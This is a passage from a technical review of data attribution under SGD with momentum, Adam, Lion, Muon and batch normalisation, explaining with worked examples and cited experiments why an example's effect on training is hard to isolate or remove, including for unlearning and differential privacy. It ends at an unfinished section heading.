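Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, tested the momentum buffer's role by emptying it between two short stages of training. They started from a saved image classifier and trained two copies for a few steps on the same 256 images, altered differently for each copy, for example by shifting colours for one and blurring for the other. Both copies then trained for the same number of steps on a shared second batch. They measured how much the distance between the two copies' predictions changed during this second stage. A positive value means training on the shared batch moved the predictions further apart.

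They did this with the buffer carried over and with the buffer reset before the second stage, for 50 combinations of network, dataset and training settings. In 14 of the 50, resetting the buffer changed the sign of the result. These are five of the combinations, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Network and dataset | $\beta$ | Buffer kept | Buffer reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.056 (0.054 to 0.058) | −0.029 (−0.031 to −0.027) |
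| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.033 (0.030 to 0.036) | −0.049 (−0.051 to −0.047) |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.90 | 0.016 (0.012 to 0.020) | −0.022 (−0.027 to −0.018) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | −0.102 (−0.110 to −0.095) | −0.110 (−0.118 to −0.102) |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 0.90 | −0.008 (−0.012 to −0.005) | 0.010 (0.006 to 0.013) |

The distances run from 0 to 1, so the first row's shift of 0.085 is sizeable for at most six steps per stage. Resetting usually brought the copies closer together, but in the last row it moved them further apart, and in the fourth row the intervals overlap. Two checks support the buffer as the cause. Copies that trained on identically altered images showed no effect, and resetting the optimiser made no difference when $\beta = 0$. Batch-normalisation statistics can't explain the result, because Sevetlidis and Pavlidis froze them.

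The experiment is less informative about how much of the first batch's effect the buffer holds. Resetting the buffers removes the difference between the two copies, but it also removes what the buffers share, which may be most of their content. Both networks then move less in the second stage, which by itself can change how their predictions separate. Swapping the buffers between the two copies would have tested the difference more directly.

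The evidence that more momentum means a larger effect is mixed. In a regression, the effect had no significant relationship with the amplification that theory predicts from $\beta$ (p = 0.14). The effect was larger at $\beta = 0.99$ than at $\beta = 0.95$ for all ten pairs of network and dataset, by 0.025 on average, but those settings also differed in how many images the two stages shared. All 256 images in the batch changed at once, so the sizes in the table are weak evidence about the effect of a single example.

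### Can momentum make one example matter more?

For convex losses, which have no separate valleys, *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) bounds the average distance between the models trained before and after one training example is replaced. Momentum raises this bound by a factor of order $1/(1-\beta)^{3/2}$, about 32 for $\beta = 0.9$.

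Most of that factor comes from larger steps. If $\eta$ is multiplied by $1-\beta$, so that each gradient contributes the same total amount to the updates as it would without momentum, and the training losses stay the same, the bound for $\beta = 0.9$ rises at most sixfold. After 90 epochs it is only about a third higher than without momentum.

*On the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (2021) shows that the effect can grow, which an upper bound can't establish. It gives a convex problem with one weight in which the worst-case effect of changing one example grows with the number of epochs, even if the learning rate decays. If momentum stops after an early phase and the learning rates fall quickly enough, the effect in that problem vanishes as the dataset gets larger. This doesn't contradict Lei and colleagues' result, which is an average over examples and datasets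 and whose bound also grows with the number of epochs. Neural-network losses are not convex, so neither result settles how momentum changes one example's effect on a real network.

### Does momentum prevent a split?

The momentum buffer is a weighted sum of gradients, so the model's weights at any step are the starting weights plus a weighted sum of gradients. As with plain SGD, each gradient has a definite share of the total change in the weights, and the shares add up exactly.

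Lei and colleagues use a combination of weight and buffer that makes this easy to see:

$$y = w - \frac{\eta\beta}{1-\beta}\,m.$$

$y$ is where the weight would come to rest if every later gradient were zero. Each gradient $g$ changes $y$ only once, by $-\tfrac{\eta}{1-\beta}g$, just as it would change the weight in plain SGD with a larger learning rate. In the worked case, $y$ runs 4, 2, 0, −1, −1. After the fourth step $y$ is −1 but the weight is 0, so looking only at the weight would suggest that $x = 4$ has had no lasting effect.

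The main obstacle under momentum, as under plain SGD, is that later gradients would have been different without the example. If the loss were linear in the model's parameters, subtracting each example's share would be exact under momentum too, provided the shares used the position-dependent weights instead of equal ones. In the worked case, the whole error of −4.375 comes from the way later gradients respond to the example's effect on the parameters. Momentum adds to that effect over later steps, and it also carries the responses forward.

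These indirect effects can be tracked by following the gap between the real and counterfactual runs in both quantities. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap in the weights and $\mu_t$ the gap in the buffer. After the example's last use, and for small gaps,

$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta_{t+1}\\ \mu_t\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} I-\eta H_t & -\eta\beta I\\ H_t & \beta I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta_t\\ \mu_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

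Deng and colleagues give the same rule for an averaging buffer. The rule replaces the $I - \eta H_t$ of plain SGD, and it is also exact for a quadratic loss and approximate otherwise. In the worked case, the gap after step 4 is 0 in the weights and 2 in the buffer. With $H = 1$, the rule gives gaps of −0.5 and 1 after step 5, as in the table. A rule for the weights alone would start from a gap of 0 and give 0 at every later step.

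Under plain SGD, a later batch with $\eta h = 1$ completely removes the example's effect. This can't happen in the linearised rule for one weight with a heavy-ball buffer. The update matrix has nonzero determinant $\beta$ whatever the curvature, so if there is a gap in the weight or the buffer, the two gaps can never both become exactly zero, though they may become negligibly small.

Each update mixes the current gradient with older ones, so undoing only the updates from batches that contained an example leaves in place what its gradient contributed to later updates. But someone with a log of every update and learning rate can recover the buffers from $m_t = -(w_{t+1}-w_t)/\eta$ and the batch gradients from $g_t = m_t - \beta m_{t-1}$. For step 2 of the worked case, this gives a gradient of $0 - 0.5 \times (-4) = 2$, even though the update was zero. In their survey, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis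 make the corresponding theoretical point that the next update need not depend on anything earlier if the description of the training state includes the optimiser's buffers, the order of the data and any other stored information.

All of this relies on the optimiser applying the buffer unchanged. Lion, one of the optimisers in Sweeney's experiments, keeps only the signs of its momentum-based update, so the examples' shares no longer sum to the update. Adam divides the buffer by a quantity that depends on past gradients.

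## Why does Adam's scaling stop contributions from adding up?

Under momentum, the gradients' shares of the change in the weights add up exactly. Under Adam they generally don't, because Adam divides the averaged gradient by a number that depends on the same gradients. For each weight separately, it computes

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}),$$

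$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The average $m$ is called the first moment and $v$ the second moment. Both start at zero, and dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ is called bias correction. Common settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

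### Two examples in one step

At the first step, bias correction gives $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$. With $\epsilon$ near zero, the update is $-\eta g_1/|g_1|$, so each parameter moves by $\eta$ in the direction opposite to its gradient's sign, regardless of the gradient's size.

Suppose the first batch contains two examples whose gradients for some weight are 1 and 3. Their average is 2, so the weight moves by $-\eta$. If we remove just one example, the gradient is still positive and the weight still moves by $-\eta$. Removing either example alone therefore has no effect on the weight immediately after the step, although the weight would not have moved if we had removed both.

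There are several ways to divide the step between them:

| Rule | Gradient 1 | Gradient 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | $-0.5\eta$ | $-0.5\eta$ | $-\eta$ |
| Share of the gradient, divisor held at 2 | $-0.25\eta$ | $-0.75\eta$ | $-\eta$ |
| A separate Adam step for each example | $-\eta$ | $-\eta$ | $-2\eta$ |

When the examples are added one at a time, whichever comes first produces the whole step and the other adds nothing. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so it credits each example with half the step, or $0.5\eta$. This is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't measure the effect of removing an example, since leaving out either one would not change the step.

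Removal effects can also add up to more than the actual step. If the gradients are −1 and 3, the average is 1 and the weight moves by $-\eta$. Removing the −1 changes nothing, but removing the 3 reverses the step, so the 3 has an effect of $-2\eta$, twice the actual step.

Bias correction doesn't cause the problem, because without it the first step at the usual settings would still have a fixed size, about $3.16\eta$, regardless of the gradient's size. *Adam Simplified* (2025) describes bias correction as an implicit learning-rate schedule. More generally, the original paper, *Adam* (2014), points out that multiplying all the gradients by the same factor leaves the steps unchanged when $\epsilon$ is zero. So although a log of updates would be enough to recover the gradients under momentum, under Adam the log must also include the gradients or the averages.

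### When the averages have a history

Later in training, the second moment contains the squares of thousands of earlier gradients, so one batch barely changes it. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a squared gradient takes about 693 steps to lose half its weight.

Suppose the gradient has been 2 at every step for a long time, so that $m = 2$ and $v = 4$, and the next batch again contains the gradients 1 and 3. When we remove an example, we still divide the sum by the batch size of 2. Removing the 1 changes this step by $-0.0248\eta$, removing the 3 by $-0.0746\eta$, and removing both by $-0.0995\eta$, so the effects within this step now almost add up.

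They no longer do once later steps are included. Suppose that the loss is linear, so every later gradient is 2 whatever happened before. The total effects are then:

| Left out of the step | Through the first moment | Through the second moment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 1 | $-0.25\eta$ | $+0.22\eta$ | $-0.03\eta$ |
| Gradient 3 | $-0.75\eta$ | $+0.47\eta$ | $-0.28\eta$ |
| Both | $-1.00\eta$ | $+0.50\eta$ | $-0.50\eta$ |

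The effects of individual examples through Adam's first moment add up, but their effects through the second moment don't, because the second moment uses the square of the batch gradient. Suppose a batch has two examples with gradients 1 and 3, so the batch gradient is their mean, 2, and its square is 4. Removing the first example, while still dividing by two, lowers the square to 2.25, and removing only the second lowers it to 0.25. Those reductions total 5.5, but removing both examples lowers the square by only 4.

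A training point's gradient pushes the parameters through the first moment, and nearly all of that push happens within a few dozen steps. The gradient also enlarges the second moment, which makes each later step slightly shorter for thousands of steps and undoes much of the push.

With a linear loss, subtracting each example's share would be exact under both plain SGD and momentum, but it fails under Adam even though no later gradient has changed. Better estimates cannot fix this, because the true effects of removing examples do not add up.

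The extreme case is a weight that only one example uses. If the weight's gradient has always been zero and the example then makes it nonzero, the next step is about $3.16\eta$. If the gradient then returns to zero, the weight moves about $32\eta$ in total. A gradient of 0.001 has the same effect as a gradient of 1,000, provided that $\epsilon$ is negligible.

### Following the weights and both averages

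Curved losses add the indirect effects described in earlier sections. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) tracks these effects by comparing two runs that start from the same weights and averages, use different gradients in one step, and use identical batches afterwards. As before, $\delta$ is the gap in the weights and $\mu$ is the gap in the first moment. Let $\nu$ be the gap in the second moment.

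If the batch gradient changes from $g$ to $g + \xi$, the gaps after that step are

$$\mu = (1-\beta_1)\,\xi, \qquad \nu = (1-\beta_2)\,(2g\xi + \xi^2), \qquad \delta \approx \Gamma\xi.$$

The $\xi^2$ term is the one that prevented the second-moment effects from adding up above. For one example in a large batch, $\xi$ is usually small and $\xi^2$ much smaller. The factor $\Gamma$ combines two routes from the gradient to the weight:

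$$\Gamma = (1-\beta_1)M + 2(1-\beta_2)\,gV,$$

where $M$ is the change in the update per unit increase in $m$, and $V$ is the change per unit increase in $v$:

$$M = -\frac{\eta}{(1-\beta_1^t)(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)}, \qquad V = \frac{\eta\,\hat m_t}{2(1-\beta_2^t)\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)^2}.$$

At the first step, with $\epsilon$ at zero, the two routes contribute $-\eta/|g|$ and $+\eta/|g|$ and cancel exactly, which is why removing an example did not change the weight. Removing it did change the two averages, so the effect appears one step later. If the second batch has a gradient of 2, the real run moves the weight by $-\eta$ again, but the run without the 3 moves it by only $-0.88\eta$. The removal effect is zero after one step and $-0.12\eta$ after two.

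For one weight, each later step changes small gaps according to

$$\begin{pmatrix}\delta_{t+1}\\ \mu_t\\ \nu_t\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} D+\Gamma H & \beta_1 M & \beta_2 V\\ (1-\beta_1)H & \beta_1 & 0\\ 2(1-\beta_2)\,gH & 0 & \beta_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta_t\\ \mu_{t-1}\\ \nu_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

$H$ is the curvature of the later batch's loss, and $D$ is 1 for Adam and slightly less for AdamW because of weight decay. The first row shows how the gaps in both averages affect the weight. The first column shows how the gap in the weight changes the later gradient, which in turn changes both averages.

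The loss depends only on the weights, so a gap in a moving average affects the loss only after a later step carries it into the weights. The effect can then grow before it fades. If the coefficients are constant and $a$ is the top-left entry, $D + \Gamma H$, then a gap that starts in the first moment is $a + \beta_1$ times as large in the weight after two steps as after one. When the curvature is slight, $a$ is close to 1 and the gap in the weight nearly doubles. Liu and Li show that such growth is possible even if all the gaps eventually shrink to zero.

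The sign of a point's effect can also change. With positive curvature, feedback through the first moment opposes the gap in the weights and can push it past zero, as in the previous section's momentum example. Feedback through the second moment can oppose or reinforce the gap, depending on the signs of the momentum, the gradient and the curvature. Even if the gap keeps its sign, the effect on the loss can change sign if the loss slopes the other way by the time the weights move.

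### Measured delays and sign changes

Liu and Li first tested this on 32 simulated quadratic problems with 512 weights each. Changing a gradient produced gaps in the weights, the first moment and the second moment, and they kept one of these gaps while resetting the other two. The effect on the loss peaked about 6 steps later when they kept the gap in the weights, 16 steps later for the first moment and 26 for the second. In a separate test, they adjusted the gradient changes to have the same immediate effect on the loss. The largest effect in the next 32 steps was typically 4.5 to 6.2 times as large, depending on the loss they measured.

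Raising $\beta_1$ from 0.5 to 0.99, while holding the first movement of the weights fixed, moved the peak from about step 5 to step 32. Step 32 was the last one tracked, so the true peak for 0.99 may come later.

The same kind of test on two small image classifiers, followed for 12 steps, shows how much of the effect sits outside the weights. The table gives the total size of the effect on a test loss, relative to keeping all three gaps:

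| Part of the gap kept | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 22% | 25% |
| First moment | 82% | 83% |
| Second moment | 3% | 1.5% |
| Weights and first moment | 103% | 101% |

Most of a batch's effect on the loss over these 12 steps was still in the momentum average right after its update. The small figures for the second moment are less informative, because with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ a batch's influence through the second moment spreads over thousands of steps, and 12 steps cover only the beginning.

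In these two networks, 57 of the 96 effects were largest when they increased the loss and 39 when they decreased it. Liu and Li then continued training Pythia language models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights and followed each changed gradient for 8 steps. In these models, 51 of the 72 largest effects were increases and 21 were decreases. All 24 effects on computer code were increases, while those on the two collections of ordinary text were mixed.

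The linear rule predicted the sign of the largest effect in 65 of the 72 cases. Its error grew with the size of the gradient change. In the image classifiers, its typical error was about 4% to 5% when the change was one sixteenth of the difference between two batches, and 39% to 63% when it was the full difference. Removing one example from a batch of 128 usually changes the gradient much less than replacing the batch, so the rule should do better for single examples, although none were tested.

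Simply measuring the immediate effect ranked the changes by their eventual size better than the linear rule in four of nine combinations of language model and text, and worse in the other five.

The effect of a change in Adam's first moment depends on the matching change in its second moment. For one gradient change in each of three Pythia models on Wikipedia text, adding only the first-moment gap changed the loss by as much as 50, 9 and 26. Adding the matching second-moment gap as well reduced the change to about 0.01. This is probably because some weights had very small second moments. A large gradient normally raises both the numerator and the divisor of Adam's update, but adding only the first-moment gap raised the numerator without raising the divisor.

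These experiments changed whole batches, mostly covered a few dozen steps or fewer, and used only one random seed for the language models. They establish that Adam delays effects, but they provide little evidence about what remains of one example's effect after a full training run.

### Does the same data have a different value under Adam?

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated Shapley values for the same dataset and network trained with SGD and with Adam. The estimates came from retraining the network on random subsets and averaging the change in validation loss that each example caused. The SGD and Adam values had a correlation of only 0.058.

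Ding and colleagues conclude that an example's value depends on the optimiser. That must be true to some extent, since Adam and SGD turn the same gradients into different updates. The size of the disagreement between Adam and SGD values is harder to interpret, because estimates from random subsets are noisy and the paper does not report how well two independent sets of Adam values correlate. If that correlation were also low, noise could explain much of the disagreement.

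They also developed a way to score examples during one Adam run, extending an earlier method for SGD. Their correlations for it measure several different things:

| Correlation | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | Scores from separate SGD and Adam runs |
| 0.84 | SGD-style scores and the effect of one actual Adam step |
| Above 0.99 | Adam-aware scores and the effect of one actual Adam step |
| 0.98 | A faster version of the Adam-aware scores and the full version |

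The abstract gives 0.11 as the agreement between SGD-style scores and true contributions under Adam, but the results section describes it as a comparison of independent runs. The introduction gives 0.74 for the SGD-style scores, but the results section gives 0.84.

Ignoring Adam's scaling still gives roughly the right ranking for a single step on the same weights. The much lower correlations come from separate runs, where the weights also follow different paths. Neither figure shows how much of the disagreement is due to the scaling alone.

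The figure of more than 0.99 shows only that the formula predicts the result of one Adam step very well. It is not evidence that the scores match what would happen if an example were missing from training, because Ding and colleagues do not compare the scores with the Shapley values they computed by retraining.

### Holding the optimiser state fixed

Under SGD, an example adds the same term to an update whatever else is in the batch. To a first approximation, its marginal contribution is therefore the same for every subset of the other examples, and its Shapley value equals that contribution. Under Adam, the marginal contribution depends on the subset, as in the example with gradients 1 and 3. Ding and colleagues restore additivity by redefining the contribution. They hold the stored averages fixed and use them to compute each example's update as if the other examples in the batch did not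 affect it. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for data attribution, uses the same kind of calculation to give each example its own Adam direction.

The scores can then be summed, but the sum need not match the real update. For the gradients 1 and 3 at the first step, each example gets an Adam step of $-\eta$, so the sum is $-2\eta$, while the real step was $-\eta$.

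The faster version by Ding and colleagues holds the divisor at its previous value too. This makes the score linear in the example's gradient, and training runs at 95% of its normal speed. The approximation is weakest at the start of training. In a test on 50 examples during the first ten steps, its correlation with the full version fell to 0.75.

Holding the optimiser's state fixed leaves out the example's effect on the divisor for the rest of the batch and all of its effects in later steps. Most of a gradient reaches the weights later, through the stored momentum, and the formula adds that momentum's effect to the score of every example in the later batch. AdamW-influence, a method by Deng and colleagues assessed in a later section, tracks the later effects instead.

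Fixed-state scores can still be useful. Ding and colleagues trained a small language model with AdamW on 5,000 film-review sentences, then retrained it without the lowest-scoring 30%. Accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 86.0% after removing a random 30% and 85.0% after removing the highest-scoring 30%. They also gave the scoring method a partial copy of a training passage and checked where the original ranked among about 1,000 passages. Its average rank was 3.4 with Adam-aware scores and 166 with SGD-style scores. A keyword search always ranked the original first, but did far worse than the Adam-aware scores on heavily reworded passages.

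### Lion and Muon

Other current optimisers transform gradients in ways that can hide an example's contribution completely for a step. Lion's update is

$$-\eta\,\text{sign}(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t),$$

so every step resembles Adam's first. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and a stored momentum of 2, removing the gradients 1 and 3 from a batch, singly or together, does not change the step. With a stored momentum of −0.1, removing the 1 still does nothing, but removing the 3 reverses the step. An example that flips no sign also stays in the momentum and may flip one later.

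Muon works on whole weight matrices. It keeps the orientation of the momentum matrix and discards how strongly the matrix stretches in each direction. For instance, it turns a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1 into the identity matrix. If removing a training example changed the 4 to a 2, the result would still be the identity, so the removal would have no effect on that step. Real implementations only approximate this operation.

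Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, compare fixed-state scores derived from different optimisers. They note that a linear scoring rule makes the scores additive but doesn't make them exact under the real update. They freeze the divisor for AdamW and the pattern of signs for Lion, and they use a simplified matrix formula for Muon.

They used these scores to choose training data for language models, scoring twice as many examples as each step needed and favouring those with higher scores. For models with 720 million weights, this selection lowered the loss on question-answering and reasoning tasks by 0.104 under AdamW and 0.049 under Muon, but raised it by 0.004 under Lion. Each result comes from a single run.

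Scores computed for the optimiser used in training were not always the most useful. Under AdamW, AdamW's scores worked best. Under Muon, Fan and colleagues got better results from AdamW's scores, and even from raw SGD gradients, than from Muon's scores. This doesn't mean that AdamW's scores measure an example's effect under Muon more accurately, because the Muon scores were an approximation and the experiment tested how well the selected data trained the model. It did not compare any score with the effect of leaving an example out.

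## Does an example still have a gradient of its own under batch normalisation?

Momentum, Adam, Lion and Muon all act on a gradient that has already been computed. Without batch normalisation, each example's term in that gradient depends only on the current weights and the example itself. Batch normalisation acts earlier, inside the network, where it normalises activations with batch statistics, so each term also depends on the other examples in the batch.

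Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the method, which normalises each signal inside the network separately. Let $h_i$ be the value of one such signal for example $i$ in a batch of $B$ examples. During training, the layer subtracts the batch mean $\bar h$, divides by the batch standard deviation $\sigma$, then rescales and shifts the result:

$$\hat h_i = \frac{h_i - \bar h}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \gamma\,\hat h_i + b.$$

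Training adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $b$ like any other weights. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose the signal is 0, 2 and 10 for the three examples in a batch. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 4.32. Without the 10, both would be 1.

| Signal | Normalised value | Normalised value without the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.93 | −1 |
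| 2 | −0.46 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.39 | – |

Removing the 10 from the batch changes the sign of the normalised value for the example with signal 2, even though that example and the weights have not changed.

Ioffe and Szegedy found this dependence useful. An example gets slightly different values each time it is batched with different examples, which makes the network less likely to overfit. When they shuffled their data more thoroughly, so that the same examples no longer repeatedly shared a batch, validation accuracy rose by about 1%.

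### Two ways to split one gradient

The batch loss is still the sum of the examples' losses, but each loss now depends on every example $x_1, \dots, x_B$ in the batch:

$$L(w) = \sum_i \ell_i(w;\, x_1, \dots, x_B) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_i \ell_i(w;\, x_i).$$

To get the gradient, one has to go back through the shared mean and variance as well as through each example's own signal. Let $r_i$ be the rate at which the loss on example $i$ rises with the layer's output for that example. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, write the derivative for the signal of example $j$ in a form equivalent to

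$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\left(r_j - \frac{1}{B}\sum_i r_i - \hat h_j\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_i r_i \hat h_i\right).$$

The term $r_j$ is the direct path. The average of the $r_i$ comes from the mean, the last term comes from the variance, and both include the other examples' errors.

In the worked batch, suppose $\gamma = 1$ and only the 10 has any error left. The derivative of its loss with respect to its normalised value is 1, and the corresponding derivatives for the other two examples are 0.

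| Signal | Derivative with mean and variance held fixed | True derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.028 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.006 |

Raising the 10 also raises the mean and the spread, so its normalised value barely moves. The loss on the 10 is four to five times as sensitive to each of the other two signals as to its own. This case is extreme because no normalised value in a batch of three can exceed 1.41, and the 10 is already close to that limit. In a batch of 256, the normalised value of an example three standard deviations from the mean still responds to its own signal 96% as strongly as it would if the mean and spread were fixed.

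We can now split the gradient of a weight that feeds into this layer in two ways. Splitting it by whose loss produced it assigns all of it to the 10, while splitting it by whose signal it passes through can also give shares to the 0 and the 2, even though neither has any error. Both splits add up exactly to the batch gradient, and without batch normalisation they are identical.

The two splits would agree again if we ignored the paths through the mean and variance, but they would no longer describe how these networks train. In early experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy found that the model blew up when they computed the normalisation outside the gradient step.

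### Leaving an example out of the batch

Neither split gives the effect of removing an example. For example, suppose a weight $w$ follows the layer, so that the network predicts $w\hat h_i$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w\hat h_i - \text{target})^2$. If $w = 0$ and the signals 0, 2 and 10 have targets 0, 1 and 1, each example's gradient with respect to $w$ is $-\text{target} \times \hat h_i$, which gives 0, 0.46 and −1.39.

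| Batch | Total gradient for $w$ |
|---|---|
| All three examples | −0.93 |
| Loss on the 10 set to zero, but its signal still in the mean and variance | 0.46 |
| The 10 removed completely | −1.00 |

The loss on the 10 adds −1.39 to the total gradient. But including the 10 in the batch changes the total by only +0.07, because it also changes the gradient of the example with signal 2 from −1 to 0.46. Anyone who reports the effect of leaving out an example therefore needs to specify whether it stayed in the batch statistics, as it does when only its loss is multiplied by zero.

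Larger batches don't necessarily fix this. One example moves the mean less in a large batch, but it affects more examples. If every target in this model is 1, the gradients sum to zero in a batch of any size, because normalised values always sum to zero. Removing an example then has no effect on the step for $w$, however large that example's own gradient is.

The same problem can affect unlearning methods that find a gradient by subtraction. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present a method designed to let organisations delete the forget set as soon as someone asks. It stores the gradient of the total loss at the end of training and later subtracts the gradient on the retain set. The difference equals the forget set's gradient if the loss is a sum of separate terms.

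Their tests include ResNet-18, an image classifier that normally contains batch normalisation. The subtraction still works if the network uses the same fixed mean and variance for both gradients. If it uses batch statistics, subtracting the gradients in the worked batch gives 0.07 instead of −1.39, so a step meant to undo the fit to the 10 would move $w$ the wrong way. The method then resets some weights and trains on the retain set, which might correct the error.

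The example's effect on a single step is still easy to compute exactly from the saved weights and batch, by taking the difference between the batch gradients with and without the example. This requires one extra batch gradient per example. Under plain SGD, this difference replaces the example's own gradient at the start of the product from the earlier section. Later batches that don't contain the example still multiply the resulting gap in the weights by $I - \eta H_t$, but $H_t$ is now the Hessian of a batch loss that doesn't separate into terms that each depend on one example.

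The finished network normalises with stored running statistics, so it processes each example separately. One can therefore compute a gradient for a single example, but it isn't the gradient used in training.

### Evidence from private training

Differentially private training is useful independent evidence, because it has to limit how much any one example can affect the model. *Opacus* (Yousefpour, Shilov et al., 2021) describes the standard algorithm, DP-SGD, which computes a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds the gradients up and adds random noise to the sum. If each gradient depends only on its own example, removing one example changes the sum by at most $C$ before noise is added, and replacing one changes it by at most $2C$.

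Batch normalisation breaks this guarantee. In the worked batch, changing the target for the 10 to −1 makes the gradients 0, 0.46 and 1.39. With $C = 0.5$, the clipped gradients add up to 0.96, but without the 10 they add up to −0.5. Removing one example therefore changes the sum by 1.46, almost three times $C$. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) states more generally that batch normalisation introduces dependencies among the clipped gradients, so the $2C$ bound fails.

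Opacus, Meta's library for private training, therefore rejects batch normalisation. Yousefpour and colleagues explain that mixing information across a batch makes it impossible to define a per-sample gradient. The documentation in the source code warns that this affects the entire model, including the weights outside the normalisation layers. The loss on an example still has a gradient for any given batch, so "impossible" is a little too strong, but the privacy guarantee needs a gradient that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, and batch normalisation rules that out.

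Running each example as a batch of one is a slow but correct way to get separate gradients in networks without batch normalisation. It doesn't work with batch normalisation, because a single value minus its own mean is always zero. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) calls batch normalisation inapplicable at that batch size.

The usual solution is to replace the network's batch normalisation layers. Opacus' *Building an Image Classifier with Differential Privacy* shows how to swap them automatically for group normalisation, which treats each image separately. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) made the same replacement throughout its Wide-ResNet image classifiers. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) followed that design in tests that included chest X-rays and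 retinal photographs. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found that group normalisation was the most common method among medical studies that reported which normalisation they used.

Batch normalisation can still work with private training if the layer computes its mean and variance differently. *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (2020) proposes a method that, as *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes it, adds public images to each batch and computes the mean and variance from those. Private examples then no longer affect one another through the layer. Another option is to limit each example's effect on the mean and variance and add noise to them. *How to DP-fy ML* also warns about losses that compare pairs of examples, because they too cannot be split into one loss per example.

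Private training needs a guarantee for the worst case, so the decision to avoid batch normalisation is good evidence that examples can affect one another's gradients, but it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

### Does batch normalisation increase memorisation?

Doan and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation makes networks memorise unusual examples. They gave random wrong labels to between 5% and 30% of the training images in four datasets. No general pattern connects these images to their labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The researchers then trained five image classifiers on the datasets, with and without batch normalisation, for 200 epochs using Adam and batches of 256, and averaged the results of five runs.

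Networks with batch normalisation consistently learned more of the wrong labels. For ResNet-50 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy on these labels was 3% to 29% lower without batch normalisation, depending on how many labels were wrong. With a learning rate ten times as high, networks without batch normalisation memorised less in 18 of 20 cases. The gap remained when Doan and colleagues compared networks after the same number of training steps, at the same test loss or at the same accuracy.

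They then estimated the influence of wrongly labelled images by training models on random subsets of the data and comparing the predictions of models trained with and without each image. The influence scores clustered at high values with batch normalisation and were more spread out without it. These estimates average over different models, so they don't measure the effect of removing an image from one particular training run.

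A membership inference attack predicts whether an example was in the training set. Doan and colleagues ran one on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect attack.

| Training data | Increase in attack score with batch normalisation |
|---|---|
| Unaltered CIFAR-10 | At least 1% |
| With 1% of images from another dataset | At least 3% |
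| With 5% of images from another dataset | At least 4% |
| With 1% or 5% wrong labels | About 5% |

However, links between examples may not be the cause, because kinds of normalisation that don't use the rest of the batch had a similar effect. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, group, instance and layer normalisation all increased memorisation compared with no normalisation. When 5% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, a vision transformer learned 99.9% of the wrong labels with layer normalisation and 21.2% without it.

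The theoretical analysis by Doan and colleagues also points to a different cause. They consider an outlier $t$ standard deviations from the batch mean, in a batch whose other examples the network already classifies well. If the outlier's input has little in common with the others, batch normalisation multiplies the improvement in the outlier's fit per step by about

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2\left(1 - \frac{1+t^2}{B}\right)^2.$$

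The factor in $B$ comes from the shared mean and variance and is always below 1. In a batch of 256, it reduces the improvement by about 8% for an outlier at three standard deviations and 19% at five. So in this analysis, sharing these statistics across examples slows memorisation, while rescaling by $\gamma/\sigma$ can speed it up. Doan and colleagues argue that this ratio grows because unlearned outliers increase $\gamma$, while ordinary examples mostly determine $\sigma$.

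Adding a penalty on the ratio to the training loss reduced accuracy on wrong labels from 100% to almost zero, while accuracy on correctly labelled images stayed close to 100%. That result fits the rescaling explanation. The study gives good reason to expect that normalised networks memorise outliers more, but it doesn't measure how much examples in a batch affect one another.

### Normalisation that keeps examples separate

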